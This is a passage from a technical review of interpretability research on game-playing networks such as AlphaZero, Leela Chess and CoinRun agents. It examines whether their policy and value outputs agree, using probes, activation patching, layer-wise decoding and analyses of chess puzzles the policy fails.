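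Whether AlphaZero plays Connect Four "optimally" depends on the standard. Grupen and colleagues judged it by the results of its games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) checked every move against a solver. AlphaZero matched the solver on 78.5% of moves in 60 self-play games and made at least one mistake in every game. In positions reached by random moves, it matched the solver in 33 of 56. The solver prefers faster wins and slower losses, so some of these mistakes would not have changed the result.

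Kong and colleagues then added a loss that trained the policy on the solver's moves and left the value's targets unchanged. The match rate rose to 84.9% in self-play and to 43 of 56 in the random positions. This made the program's play more accurate, but not necessarily more consistent with its value estimates. If the value is wrong in some position, a policy that learns the right move there will agree less with the value.

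Training on more varied positions is another possible remedy. According to Kong and colleagues, self-play that always begins from the opening position can give too little training signal for important positions deeper in the game. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) tested Go-Exploit, a method designed to address this. In 9 × 9 Go, its four variants won 75–80% of their games against AlphaZero early in training and 64–67% later. By the end of training, all the programs had reached similar strength.

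### Problems with the divergence

Grupen and colleagues describe misalignment as a contradiction between the network's two outputs, but they compute divergence using the search policy, which already depends on the value. Suppose the raw policy and the value both favour move A, but the search finds that A loses three moves later and gives most of its visits to B. The divergence will be large even though the two outputs agreed.

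The divergence also leaves out V(s), the value of the current position. Grupen and colleagues illustrate misalignment with a position where the policy picks a winning move but V(s) predicts a loss. Network 4 in the earlier table has a similar contradiction, yet its divergence is 0.

Even full agreement doesn't usually give a divergence of 0. The values lie between −1 and 1, so softmax can make one move at most e², or about 7.4, times as probable as another. Suppose a Connect Four position has seven legal moves, of which one wins and six lose, and the network evaluates them all perfectly. The value-derived probability of the winning move is

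e / (e + 6/e) = 2.718 / (2.718 + 2.207) ≈ 0.55.

If the search policy gives the winning move a probability of 1, the divergence is log(1 / 0.55), or 0.59. With only two legal moves it would be 0.13, and with sixteen it would be 1.11. The divergence can be even higher when all the moves are equally good:

| Seven legal moves | Search policy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| One wins, six lose | All on the winning move | 0.59 |
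| One wins, six lose | All on one losing move | 2.59 |
| All win | All on one move | 1.95 |
| All win | Equal for every move | 0 |

A program that picks one of seven winning moves still has a divergence of 1.95, which is higher than either average for AlphaZero on the misjudged positions. The 0.425 for VISA-VIS in Connect Four is lower than the 0.59 for perfect agreement in the first row. It's impossible to tell how close these averages are to full agreement without knowing how many legal moves each position had and how the moves' values were distributed.

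Positions where the values barely distinguish the moves occur in practice. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) describes a Hex position in which AlphaZero could have won at once but chose a move that delayed the win by a turn. Every move had a value above 0.99. A softmax over these values would give every move almost the same probability, so any policy with a clear preference would have a high divergence.

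This makes one tic-tac-toe result hard to interpret. A version of AlphaZero that began its training games from random positions had almost no large value errors but a higher divergence than ordinary AlphaZero. Grupen and colleagues concluded that accurate values don't guarantee agreement with the policy. This is true in principle, but accurate values may also make the search more decisive, which can raise the divergence. Similarly, if choosing some moves from w made VISA-VIS's search policy more even, this could have lowered the divergence without resolving any contradictions.

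Dividing the values by a small temperature before applying softmax would fix part of the problem. With a temperature of 0.1, the divergence in the first row would be almost 0, but in the third row it would still be 1.95.

Another measure is the gap between the highest value after any move and the value after the raw policy's top move. The gap is 0 when the network passes the top-move test, however many legal moves there are, and close to 0 when the best moves are nearly equal in value. It would be less than 0.01 in the Hex position and at least 0.34 in Leela's queen ending.

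The evidence of value errors is stronger, because Grupen and colleagues measured them against exact results. Their tic-tac-toe results show that a program can play optimally from the opening position while its value is badly wrong elsewhere. The positions where the policy chooses a winning move and the value predicts a loss are also real contradictions. Grupen and colleagues call these frequent but don't give a count. VISA-VIS's lower divergence shows that its search policy moved closer to the softmax of its values, but not how much the raw policy and the value had contradicted each other before.

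### Which output matters more in play

When the policy and the value disagree, the effect on play depends on how the program uses them. In an appendix, Neumann and Gros consider what would happen if someone replaced one output of a trained network:

| Replacement | Effect on an actor-critic program | Effect on AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | None | Almost random play |
| Uniform policy | Not discussed | Somewhat weaker play |

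An actor-critic program chooses its actions from the policy alone, so changing the value after training doesn't change those actions. AlphaZero's search uses both outputs, but in a long search Q outweighs the policy's bonus. Neumann and Gros present the replacements as an "intuitive explanation" and report no measurements of them.

A uniform policy probably does more damage when there are more legal moves. Neumann and Gros used 300 simulations per move in Connect Four, which would give each of the seven possible moves about 43 visits if divided evenly. In Go, 1,600 simulations divided among 250 moves would give each only about 6, which leaves little room to look further ahead. In the first AlphaGo, removing the policy network did more damage than removing the value network, although the program could still use rollouts to evaluate positions without the value network.

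The claim about the value depends on what replaces the value head's output. Suppose the value head returned 0 for every position. As long as the search reached no finished games, Q would be the same for every move, and the selection score would depend only on the bonus. The search would choose the move with the highest P / (1 + visits), so the visit counts would be roughly proportional to the policy's probabilities. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, 100 simulations would give about 60, 30 and 10 visits. The program would usually play the same move as its raw policy, so its play would be far from random. Random values would do more harm, because the search would favour lines that happened to get high values.

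Wang's small-board tournaments come closest to measuring this. Networks with an untrained value head did best in Gobang, and networks with an untrained policy head did best in 6 × 6 Othello and Connect Four, which suggests that which output matters more depends on the game. However, Wang trained these networks with only one loss throughout, whereas Neumann and Gros consider replacing an output after normal training.

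A direct test would be easy to run because it would require no further training. Researchers could take one trained network, replace its outputs one at a time, and play test games with different numbers of simulations.

### Different goals in one network

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a clear case in which a policy and a value with a shared trunk learned different things. The team used PPO to train a program on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin for testing, the program generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

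To find out what the value depended on, they averaged it over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. It was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no significant difference.

The team then changed the wall at the end so that the player could pass through it. The value was highest when the player was just to the left of the wall, so a policy that agreed with the value would have stayed there. But each of the 114 times the program reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the value had learned to predict a reward at the wall.

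In training, both rules worked equally well, because the level ended when the player reached the coin beside the wall. When the team put the coin in a random position in just 2% of the training levels, the policy was much less likely to ignore it.

At the wall, the network failed a version of the top-move test because its preferred action led away from the highest value. The policy and the value had separate layers on top of a shared convolutional trunk, and sharing the trunk was not enough to make them agree in an unfamiliar situation. Someone who had examined only the value would have wrongly predicted that the program would stop there. Langosco and colleagues note that a policy could pursue the wrong goal even if the value were entirely correct.

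AlphaZero may be less prone to this kind of disagreement than PPO, because its policy learns from a search that compares the values of possible future positions, while PPO's policy learns without one. Search would also change the effect of a disagreement. The CoinRun program did not use its value when choosing actions, but a program with tree search would weigh the high value at the wall against the policy's preference for moving right, and with enough simulations it might stay at the wall.

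## What can be read from the shared layers

In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun network, the policy and value heads shared a convolutional trunk but learned different rules. A concept found in a shared trunk, such as "the opponent's queen can be captured", may therefore influence the policy head, the value head, both or neither.

### One concept, two possible uses

Researchers often represent a concept as a direction, a list of numbers with one entry for each activation. Adding the direction to the activations imitates a position where the concept is more strongly present.

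Suppose a trunk ends in two activations. The policy head scores one move as 3 times the first plus 1 times the second. If we leave out the tanh function, which barely changes inputs near 0, the value head's output is 0.2 times the first plus 0.1 times the second. Adding the direction (1, −1) to the activations raises the move's score by 3 − 1 = 2 and the value by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

The change of 2 in the move's score and the change of 0.1 in the value have different units, so their ratio of 20 doesn't measure how much more the policy depends on this concept than the value does. If the move had a probability of 10% and the other moves' scores stayed the same, adding 2 to its score would multiply its odds by e², or about 7.4, and raise its probability to about 45%. In a game without draws, adding 0.1 to the value raises the predicted chance of winning by 5 percentage points.

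One way to compare the changes in the two outputs is to divide each change by that output's standard deviation across positions. If the move scores change by 2 and have a standard deviation of 4, and the value changes by 0.1 and has a standard deviation of 0.2, both change by half a standard deviation, so the concept matters equally to both by this measure. If the value's standard deviation were 0.5, the same change of 0.1 would be only a fifth of a standard deviation.

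The policy depends only on the differences between the moves' scores. If the direction raised every move's score by 2, the softmax would produce the same policy.

Other directions in the same two activations affect only one output:

| Direction added | Change in the move's score | Change in the value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | +2 | +0.1 |
| (1, −2) | +1 | 0 |
| (1, −3) | 0 | −0.1 |

A probe is a small model that learns to read a concept from the activations. It could read all three directions equally well, because it doesn't use either head's weights. If the trunk had a third activation that both heads multiplied by 0, a probe could read a concept from it, even though neither output would depend on it.

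The middle layers of a trunk are harder to interpret than the last layers. A concept in the middle layers may be used to compute a later feature, and only that feature may reach the policy or value head.

### Three ways to connect a concept to an output

Activation patching uses two positions that differ in one detail, such as whether a pawn guards a certain square. The researcher runs the network on the second position and saves its activations, then runs it on the first and replaces one activation with its saved counterpart. Any change in the outputs comes from that replacement. Recording the value as well as the policy takes almost no extra computation, because the same run produces both.

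The gradient of an output is a guide to how the activations affect it, and it takes less computation than patching because one backward calculation per output covers every activation, while patching needs a new run for each replacement. In the two-activation example, the gradient is (3, 1) for the move's score and (0.2, 0.1) for the value. Multiplying each entry by the matching entry of the direction and adding the products gives the same 2 and 0.1 as before.

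However, a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, which can be misleading for the value. Suppose the value is tanh(h), where h is an activation equal to 2. The value is 0.96, but its gradient is only 0.07 because tanh flattens out near 1. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives h a contribution of 0.14, although setting h to 0 would reduce the value from 0.96 to 0. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient as h rises from 0 to 2. The average is 0.48, and multiplying it by 2 gives the full 0.96. Without this correction, a comparison of the two heads would understate how much activations affect the value in positions that are almost won or lost.

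A researcher can also decode an intermediate layer by feeding its activations into an output head, skipping the later layers. This is possible because each layer of a residual network or a transformer adds its result to the same list of numbers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) decodes Leela's policy layer by layer in this way. Doing the same with the value head would show whether the two outputs settle at the same depth. If the policy already ranked a move highest at layer 8, a concept that first appeared at layer 11 could not have caused that ranking.

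Decoding through the policy head can miss features that are present, because the head reads only certain directions and a feature may be stored in others, as Litman (2026) points out in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts throughout the program's trunk. Some, such as king safety and mobility, came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8. The team programmed another 116, including forks and pins.

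Each of the trunk's 20 blocks produces 16,384 activations. For every concept, the team trained a separate probe on each block at many stages of AlphaZero's training. Each probe was a weighted sum of the block's activations, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. The team trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions.

For concepts with a numerical score, the team measured accuracy with r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. They also trained probes on the network's raw input, to see what the trunk's calculations added, and trained others to predict random numbers, to check that a probe could not fit just any target.

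Probes could easily read many concepts from the trunk. From 64,000 training steps onward, probes placed after the tenth block predicted Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75. Probes for whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move kept getting more accurate through the trunk. The trunk therefore seems to calculate at least one move ahead, which would help with both choosing a defence and judging who is winning.

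Accuracy for threats in general and for material imbalances peaked in an early block and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that these concepts feed into further calculations in later layers, not directly into the policy or the value. The later layers may also store them in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

A probe may also read something other than the concept it is named after. Among the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off, the prediction was too favourable to White in 12, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish handles such captures in its search, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for them, but the probe's prediction apparently reflected them.

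None of these probes involved either output. To study the value, McGrath and colleagues predicted it from the scores of several concepts, using the formula

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b),

where each c is a concept's score and the weights w and the constant b are fitted to the network's values. Material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. When the team used only the differences in piece counts, the weights for the pieces approached the values that chess players conventionally give them.

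The concept scores in this formula came from the position, not from the trunk's activations. The formula can show that the value tends to be higher when the king is safer, but not that the value head uses the activations that a probe can read king safety from. If safe kings and mobile pieces often occur together, the value might depend mainly on mobility.

The team did not do a matching analysis of the policy, but they tracked which opening moves it chose during training. Standard openings became popular between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, around the time when many concepts became readable. This timing doesn't show which concepts changed which moves.

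Probe results from two training runs were very similar, yet different runs could produce quite different policies. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, one network assigned a probability of 92.8% to Black's knight move to f6, while another assigned 89.2% to the pawn move a6. Both replies are sound, so general concepts such as material and king safety would probably not reveal the difference.

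McGrath and colleagues also broke each block's activations into 36 patterns without choosing any concepts in advance. One pattern seemed to mark good moves for the player whose turn it was, such as capturing an undefended queen, and may influence the choice of move. They did not test this by changing the activations, and they could not explain most of the patterns in later blocks.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that may go beyond human knowledge. They gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four improved at solving such positions. This is evidence that people can learn the concepts, although the group was very small. It doesn't show which head uses the concepts, because a person could use a concept to choose a move even if the network used it only to predict the game's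 result.

### Probes and behaviour in Hex

The standard objection to probes is that they show only that information is present, not that the network uses it. A probe might also do much of the calculation itself, by learning to derive the concept from simpler information. Control experiments can address this second problem, but showing that the network uses the information requires testing its outputs or play.

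In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues used both probes and tests of play to study nine concepts that human Hex players use. One is the bridge, two stones separated by two empty cells that both touch each stone. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other and still connect the stones.

For each concept, the team generated 2,500 boards to train and test probes on every layer. As a control, they rearranged the cells in the same way on every board, which preserved the information but made the patterns meaningless in Hex. Each probe's score was its accuracy on the real boards minus its accuracy on the rearranged ones.

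To test the program's play, the team built 100 boards per concept. On a bridge board, the opponent plays in one of the two empty cells, and the program loses unless it replies in the other. The team ran these tests on the raw policy and on the full program with search, at 21 stages of training.

By the end of training, the program could use all the connecting patterns to win. The full program, with search, began passing the tests before the raw policy did, and play began to improve before probe accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues concluded that the search finds a concept first and the network learns it later, as the policy is trained to match the search.

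"Discovers a concept" may overstate what the search does. On the test boards, the pattern was already connected to the edges, so the game was nearly over. A search could find the right reply by following the moves to the end of the game, even if the trunk had no representation of a bridge.

The tests covered the policy and the search but not the value alone. Lovering and colleagues considered whether training the value might first put a concept into the trunk, where it would then benefit the search. The order of the improvements is evidence against this, but they recorded an improvement only once it reached 5% above the starting level, so they could have missed a weaker signal. Comparing the network's values for boards with intact and broken bridges at each stage would test the idea more directly.

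The layer where a concept is easiest to read doesn't show which output uses it either. Patterns that could win the game at once were most readable in the final layers, and patterns with only long-term importance in the middle ones. One explanation the team offers is that the immediate patterns feed directly into the choice of move. But an immediate win should also bring the value close to +1, so these patterns should be just as useful to the value head.

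The program performed less well on cells that can no longer affect the result. At the end of training, it still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests. A wasted move does not necessarily lose the game, as with the move that delayed a certain win in the earlier Hex example.

Lovering and colleagues found that results on their probes and tests of play improve in a consistent order, but this is a correlation. They did not test whether failing to recognise a concept on a particular board causes the program to misplay it.

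### Future moves in Leela

Activation patching can test whether a network uses the information in its activations, because it changes them and measures the effect. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues applied it to chess puzzles with a single winning move. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though that move doesn't involve h4.

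The team began with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but that were hard for a much smaller network. They made an altered copy of each position by adding, removing or moving one piece, choosing changes that made the winning move fail but barely affected the small network's output. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.

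In layer 10, replacing the activations for the third move's destination (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. As expected, the altered square and the first move's destination also had large effects at some depths. Replacing the activations for the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

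The team also found part of the route the information takes. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which carry information between squares and are unrelated to the policy and value heads. One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Zeroing the weight for these two squares lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This effect was much larger than that of zeroing the other 4,095 weights together.

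Other attention heads link squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. The team took only the heads that matched the moving piece and blocked the information they carried from the third move's destination. This lowered the correct move's log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

Finally, a probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the higher accuracy depended on what the network had learned in training.

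These results largely answer the objection that the information might be present but unused. The probe can read the future move, and patching shows that the policy depends on activations at that move's destination. However, patching replaces everything stored for the square, so a stricter test would change only the directions that the probe reads.

Jenner and colleagues measured all these effects on the policy. They used the value only to discard altered positions that clearly improved the player's prospects. The value may depend on the same calculations, which take place in the shared trunk.

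The effects on the two outputs might differ because Leela's heads use information from the squares differently. The policy head scores a move from its start and destination squares, so information about h4 must reach one of the knight's two squares to affect the knight move's score. The value head in this network reads all 64 squares, so it could use the information at h4 directly. Replacing the activations for h4 might therefore lower both outputs, while cutting the link in layer 12 might lower the policy's probability for the knight move and leave the value almost unchanged. Recording Leela's win, draw and loss probabilities in the same runs would test this.

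The findings apply to difficult puzzles that Leela solves and may not hold in ordinary positions. They were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves and sorted the puzzles into groups by which moves landed on the same square. The attention head in layer 12 had its largest effect when the opponent captured on the first move's destination and the third move went elsewhere. Patching the fifth move's destination had a strong effect in some groups and almost none in others. A probe predicted the seventh move's destination with low accuracy, but better than on a random network.

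The results for the opponent's moves show why researchers need to test separately whether information is present in the shared layers and whether the network uses it. Probes could read the destination squares of the second and fourth moves, which are the opponent's. But when these squares differed from the destinations of the player's own moves, patching the activations there had no significant direct effect on the policy. The value head might use this information, because the strength of the opponent's reply affects who is winning. Cruz, too, measured only the log odds of the correct move, which depend on the policy head, so the experiment didn't test this possibility.

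Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play per puzzle. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Altering the squares that mattered to one line often led the network to choose the other, which suggests that it considers more than one line before choosing.

### The same concept at different depths

The part of a network that matters for a concept can change even when the parameters are fixed. Litman studied Maia-3, a transformer that imitates human chess players. It takes the player's rating as an input, so the same network can imitate a player rated 700 or one rated 2,500.

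For each of four pieces, Litman collected 500 positions where that piece could fork the enemy king and queen by attacking both at once. At 19 ratings from 700 to 2,500, he removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and measured the change in the forking move's score. He then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighting each head by the size of the change. If removing heads changed the score by a total of 3 in layer 2 and 1 in layer 6, the average would be (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4, or layer 3.

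In positions where the fork was the network's top move at every rating, the average depth increased at each of the 18 steps up in rating. The network has only eight layers, and the total shift was 0.88 layers for knight forks and between 0.52 and 0.55 for forks by other pieces. As the rating rose, one attention head in layer 2 had a fairly constant effect, while two heads in later layers became four to eight times as important for knight forks. At a rating of 2,500, those two later heads accounted for 30% of the total effect.

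As the rating rose, blunders became less probable, but the calculations behind their scores also moved deeper. Growing confidence in a good move therefore does not fully explain the shift.

A result for one rating may not hold for another, which makes it harder to assign a concept to an attention head. Litman measured only Maia-3's move scores, not its predictions of a win, draw or loss. He measured each move's score on its own, so a head that raised every score equally would count as important even though removing it would leave the policy unchanged. Subtracting the average change across all legal moves would correct this.

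### Coins and buzzsaws in a shared network

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, come closest to connecting the same features with both outputs. They trained a CoinRun network in which the policy and the value share every layer except the last, which has one output for the value and nine for the action scores.

The team used integrated gradients to measure how activations in the third of five convolutional layers contributed to the value. They then grouped the activations into a few features, most of which responded to recognisable objects. Coins usually raised the value, while enemies and buzzsaws usually lowered it.

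These features also explained some errors. For a single step, the predicted chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because the coin feature responded to a curved shape in the background. At another point, it fell from 94% to 85% when the buzzsaw feature responded to the player's character. Neither error lasted long enough to affect what the program did.

Features were much harder to interpret in networks trained on few levels. Two researchers judged 4–53% of features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, and 70–96% in networks trained on 100,000. These judgements were subjective, but the networks trained on 100 levels also completed only 62–64% of new levels, against 99% for those trained on 100,000. With 100 levels, the value rose smoothly as the player advanced, as in Raileanu and Fergus's experiment, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. Memorising levels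 may therefore make a shared trunk harder to interpret as well as less reliable.

To test whether the features mattered to play, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights so that the next layer ignored one feature. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the program to fail:

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
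|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The program uses the policy to choose its actions, so these failures show that the policy used features the team had found by studying the value. The edits also had quite specific effects. Removing the buzzsaw feature made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common but had no measurable effect on other failures.

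However, the edit did not remove all the information about buzzsaws. When the team made buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed because of them in 32.20% of levels, far more often than the edited network did with visible buzzsaws. The network must therefore have had another way of detecting them. If removing one feature has little effect on an output, the output may still use the concept, because another feature may supply the same information.

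The evidence about the value is less direct. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so a network that adds 1 percentage point to the value for each would make almost the same predictions on normal levels as one that adds 3 for the coin and subtracts 1 for the wall. Integrated gradients would nevertheless describe the two networks differently. Moving the coin away from the wall, as Langosco and colleagues did, would help to distinguish them.

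Hilton and colleagues did not report how their edits changed the value. Running the original and edited networks on the same images would show whether removing the buzzsaw feature affects the value as strongly as it affects the policy.

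## A case in chess: wins the policy passes over

Most experiments on shared trunks recorded either the policy or the value, but not both. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* when revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) recorded both for thousands of chess puzzles that Leela's policy gets wrong. In nearly all of these puzzles, the value is higher after the winning move than after the move the policy ranks first. But the value of the puzzle position is low, so neither output reflects the win until the winning move has been played.

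### A policy from every layer

The network is the 15-layer transformer from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, with about 95 million parameters and layers numbered 0 to 14. To read a policy after layer 10, Sandmann and colleagues use a method called the logit lens. They zero out everything that layers 11 to 14 would add and pass the result to the unchanged policy head. Each layer in Leela also rescales the running total of activations, so they keep the later layers' rescaling steps. Otherwise, the policy head would receive activations in a form that never occurred in training.

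Other researchers train a small decoder for each layer to reproduce the network's final output. This training penalises the differences between the early and final policies that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to study. Their method has no trained parameters, but it involves choices, such as whether to keep the constants that the later layers' rescaling steps add. Keeping them changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

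In a study first posted in August 2025, Sandmann and colleagues reported that playing strength rises through the layers while the ranking of moves keeps changing. In a tournament between the decoded policies, the one read before any transformer layer rated 354, the one after layer 11 rated 1,121, and the full network rated 2,264. The last three layers account for about 60% of the gain. Until about layer 12, a decoded policy's move ranking has little in common with the final ranking. The early policies play weakly, but they sometimes rank the right move first when the full network doesn't.

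### The forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if its correct first move is the top move after some earlier layer but not in the final policy. They searched about 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and also required that:

- the solution lasts at least three moves, counting the opponent's reply, and the first move doesn't give checkmate;
- a much weaker network gives the first move a probability below 5%, so the puzzle is hard;
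- the weaker network gives the opponent's reply a probability above 70%, so the reply is close to forced;
- the full network gives each of the player's later moves in the solution a probability above 50%.

This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. For comparison, the team collected 23,601 hard puzzles that the final policy solves.

The name "forgotten puzzles" suggests that the network worked out the solution and then lost it. In some of these puzzles, the correct move already ranks first after layer 0, which is too early for much calculation. A general bias toward captures and checks could put it there. To test for calculation, the team repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. In 85.9% of the puzzles tested, patching the square where the player's second move lands lowered the correct move's log odds further than 95% of patches to random squares did.

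The team also cut the link in layer 12 between that square and the first move's destination in 2,068 puzzles where they had found look-ahead by patching and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. The move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other links in the same attention head. Look-ahead therefore supports at least some of the early solutions. The share may be higher than these figures suggest, because the information can also take other routes.

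### What the value head gives before and after the move

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the correct move above the position after the policy's top move. The team selected puzzles that the policy gets wrong, so all of them fail the top-move test, but they didn't select for the value head being right. They did require the network to handle the rest of the solution well, which may have raised the figure somewhat.

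For the puzzle position itself, the average predictions are quite different:

| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

In the forgotten puzzles, the value head assigns a higher probability to a loss than to a win before the winning move is played. Both outputs miss the win, so they don't contradict each other. The apparent conflict comes from comparing the policy for one position with the values for the positions that follow. The network computes those values in separate runs, after the sacrifice or check has been played and there is one fewer move to foresee.

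Sandmann and colleagues also applied the one-ply test. Under the raw policy, the one-ply expansion gives an average win probability of 23.0% for the forgotten puzzles, close to the 21.6% that the value head gives directly. Draws and losses match less closely. The value head predicts a draw 42.1% of the time, against 36.0% in the expansion.

The expansion also shows where the remaining 23.0% comes from:

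| Type of move | Policy's probability | Win probability afterwards | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct move | 16.9% | 75.7% | 12.8 points |
| Moves that lead to a roughly equal position | 28.3% | 15.3% | 4.3 points |
| Moves that leave the player slightly better | 8.4% | 36.4% | 3.1 points |
| Moves that leave the player slightly worse | 18.7% | 8.4% | 1.6 points |
| Losing moves | 27.0% | 3.3% | 0.9 points |
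| Other winning moves | 0.7% | 47.0% | 0.3 points |

More than half of the predicted wins come from the probability the policy still gives to the correct move. The value can be well above zero wins even when the policy's top move is wrong, because the value depends on all the move probabilities, while the puzzle's score depends only on the top move.

### Puzzle 58Ib0

In the Lichess puzzle 58Ib0, White can capture on g7 with a rook, giving check. Black can take the rook, but White then wins Black's queen. The policy prefers a quiet king move to f1:

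| Position | Policy's probability | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before White moves | – | 20.0% | 8.2% | 71.8% |
| After rook takes g7 | 31.6% | 99.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| After king to f1 | 53.0% | 0.9% | 7.9% | 91.1% |

The value head evaluates both moves correctly. Stockfish puts White about six pawns ahead after the sacrifice and two and a half behind after the king move. On a scale from −1 to +1, the value head gives them 0.99 and −0.90, so the gap between the best move and the policy's top move is about 1.9 out of a possible 2.

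After layer 10, the sacrifice had a probability of 82.7% and the king move 0.3%. The sacrifice still had 80.7% after layer 12, then fell to 50.8% after layer 13 and 31.6% in the final policy. The king move rose to 6.2%, 30.4% and 53.0% at the same three points.

The one-ply expansion for this puzzle is

0.316 × 99.5% + 0.530 × 0.9% + (other moves) ≈ 31.5% + 0.5% + 0.0% = 32.0%,

which is 12 points above the 20.0% that the value head gives directly. The close match in the averages doesn't hold here, and it doesn't hold in the other five forgotten puzzles for which Sandmann and colleagues print full probabilities. Doing the same calculation for each gives:

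| Winning move | Policy's probability | Direct win prediction | One-ply expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes g7 (58Ib0) | 31.6% | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Queen takes b1 | 36.0% | 8.3% | 35.8% |
| Queen takes c8 | 28.7% | 12.3% | 28.9% |
| Rook takes g4 | 12.1% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| Pawn to g5 | 11.2% | 1.8% | 11.6% |
| Queen takes f1 | 5.8% | 1.4% | 6.0% |

In all six puzzles, the value head predicts fewer wins than its own values one move later imply. These puzzles were chosen as illustrations, so they aren't a fair sample, and for the averages to match, the direct prediction must be close to the expansion or above it in many other puzzles. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over 8,648 puzzles. The average absolute gap per puzzle would better measure how consistent the value head is.

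### A shift towards safe play

The solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, but the final policy ranks a quiet move first in 68.3% of them. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe moves, which works well in most positions but not in puzzles.

To measure this, they used concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation function, as McGrath and colleagues had done with AlphaZero. But instead of looking for the concepts in the activations, they calculated how much each layer's policy would change them:

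preference for a concept = Σ (move's probability) × (change in the concept's score after the move).

Suppose one move improves the safety of the player's king by 20 points and another reduces it by 40. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 has a preference of 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 40 = −22. If a later layer changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the preference becomes +8.

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The last layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This shift is only a correlation, and Stockfish's scores may not match what the network computes.

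The team then tried to reverse the shift by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the activations while the network runs. For each concept and layer, they calculated the direction that most increases the full network's preference for the concept, averaged over ordinary positions. They scaled it to a fraction of the activations' usual size and added it to all 64 squares.

The best setting shifted the activations after layer 13, just before the final layer, away from reducing the opponent's threats by half the activations' usual size. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more and lost 129 it had previously solved, which raised the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.5%. Sandmann and colleagues then removed the 53 forgotten puzzles that also appeared in the general set and applied the same setting to the rest. The network solved 71.7% of these.

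The 71.7% figure calls for caution because the unsteered network fails every forgotten puzzle by definition. Randomly shuffling the policy could also recover some of these puzzles, and it couldn't lose any. The net gain on the general set is more reliable evidence because it also counts losses. On that set, random directions of the same size did much worse than the safety-related ones.

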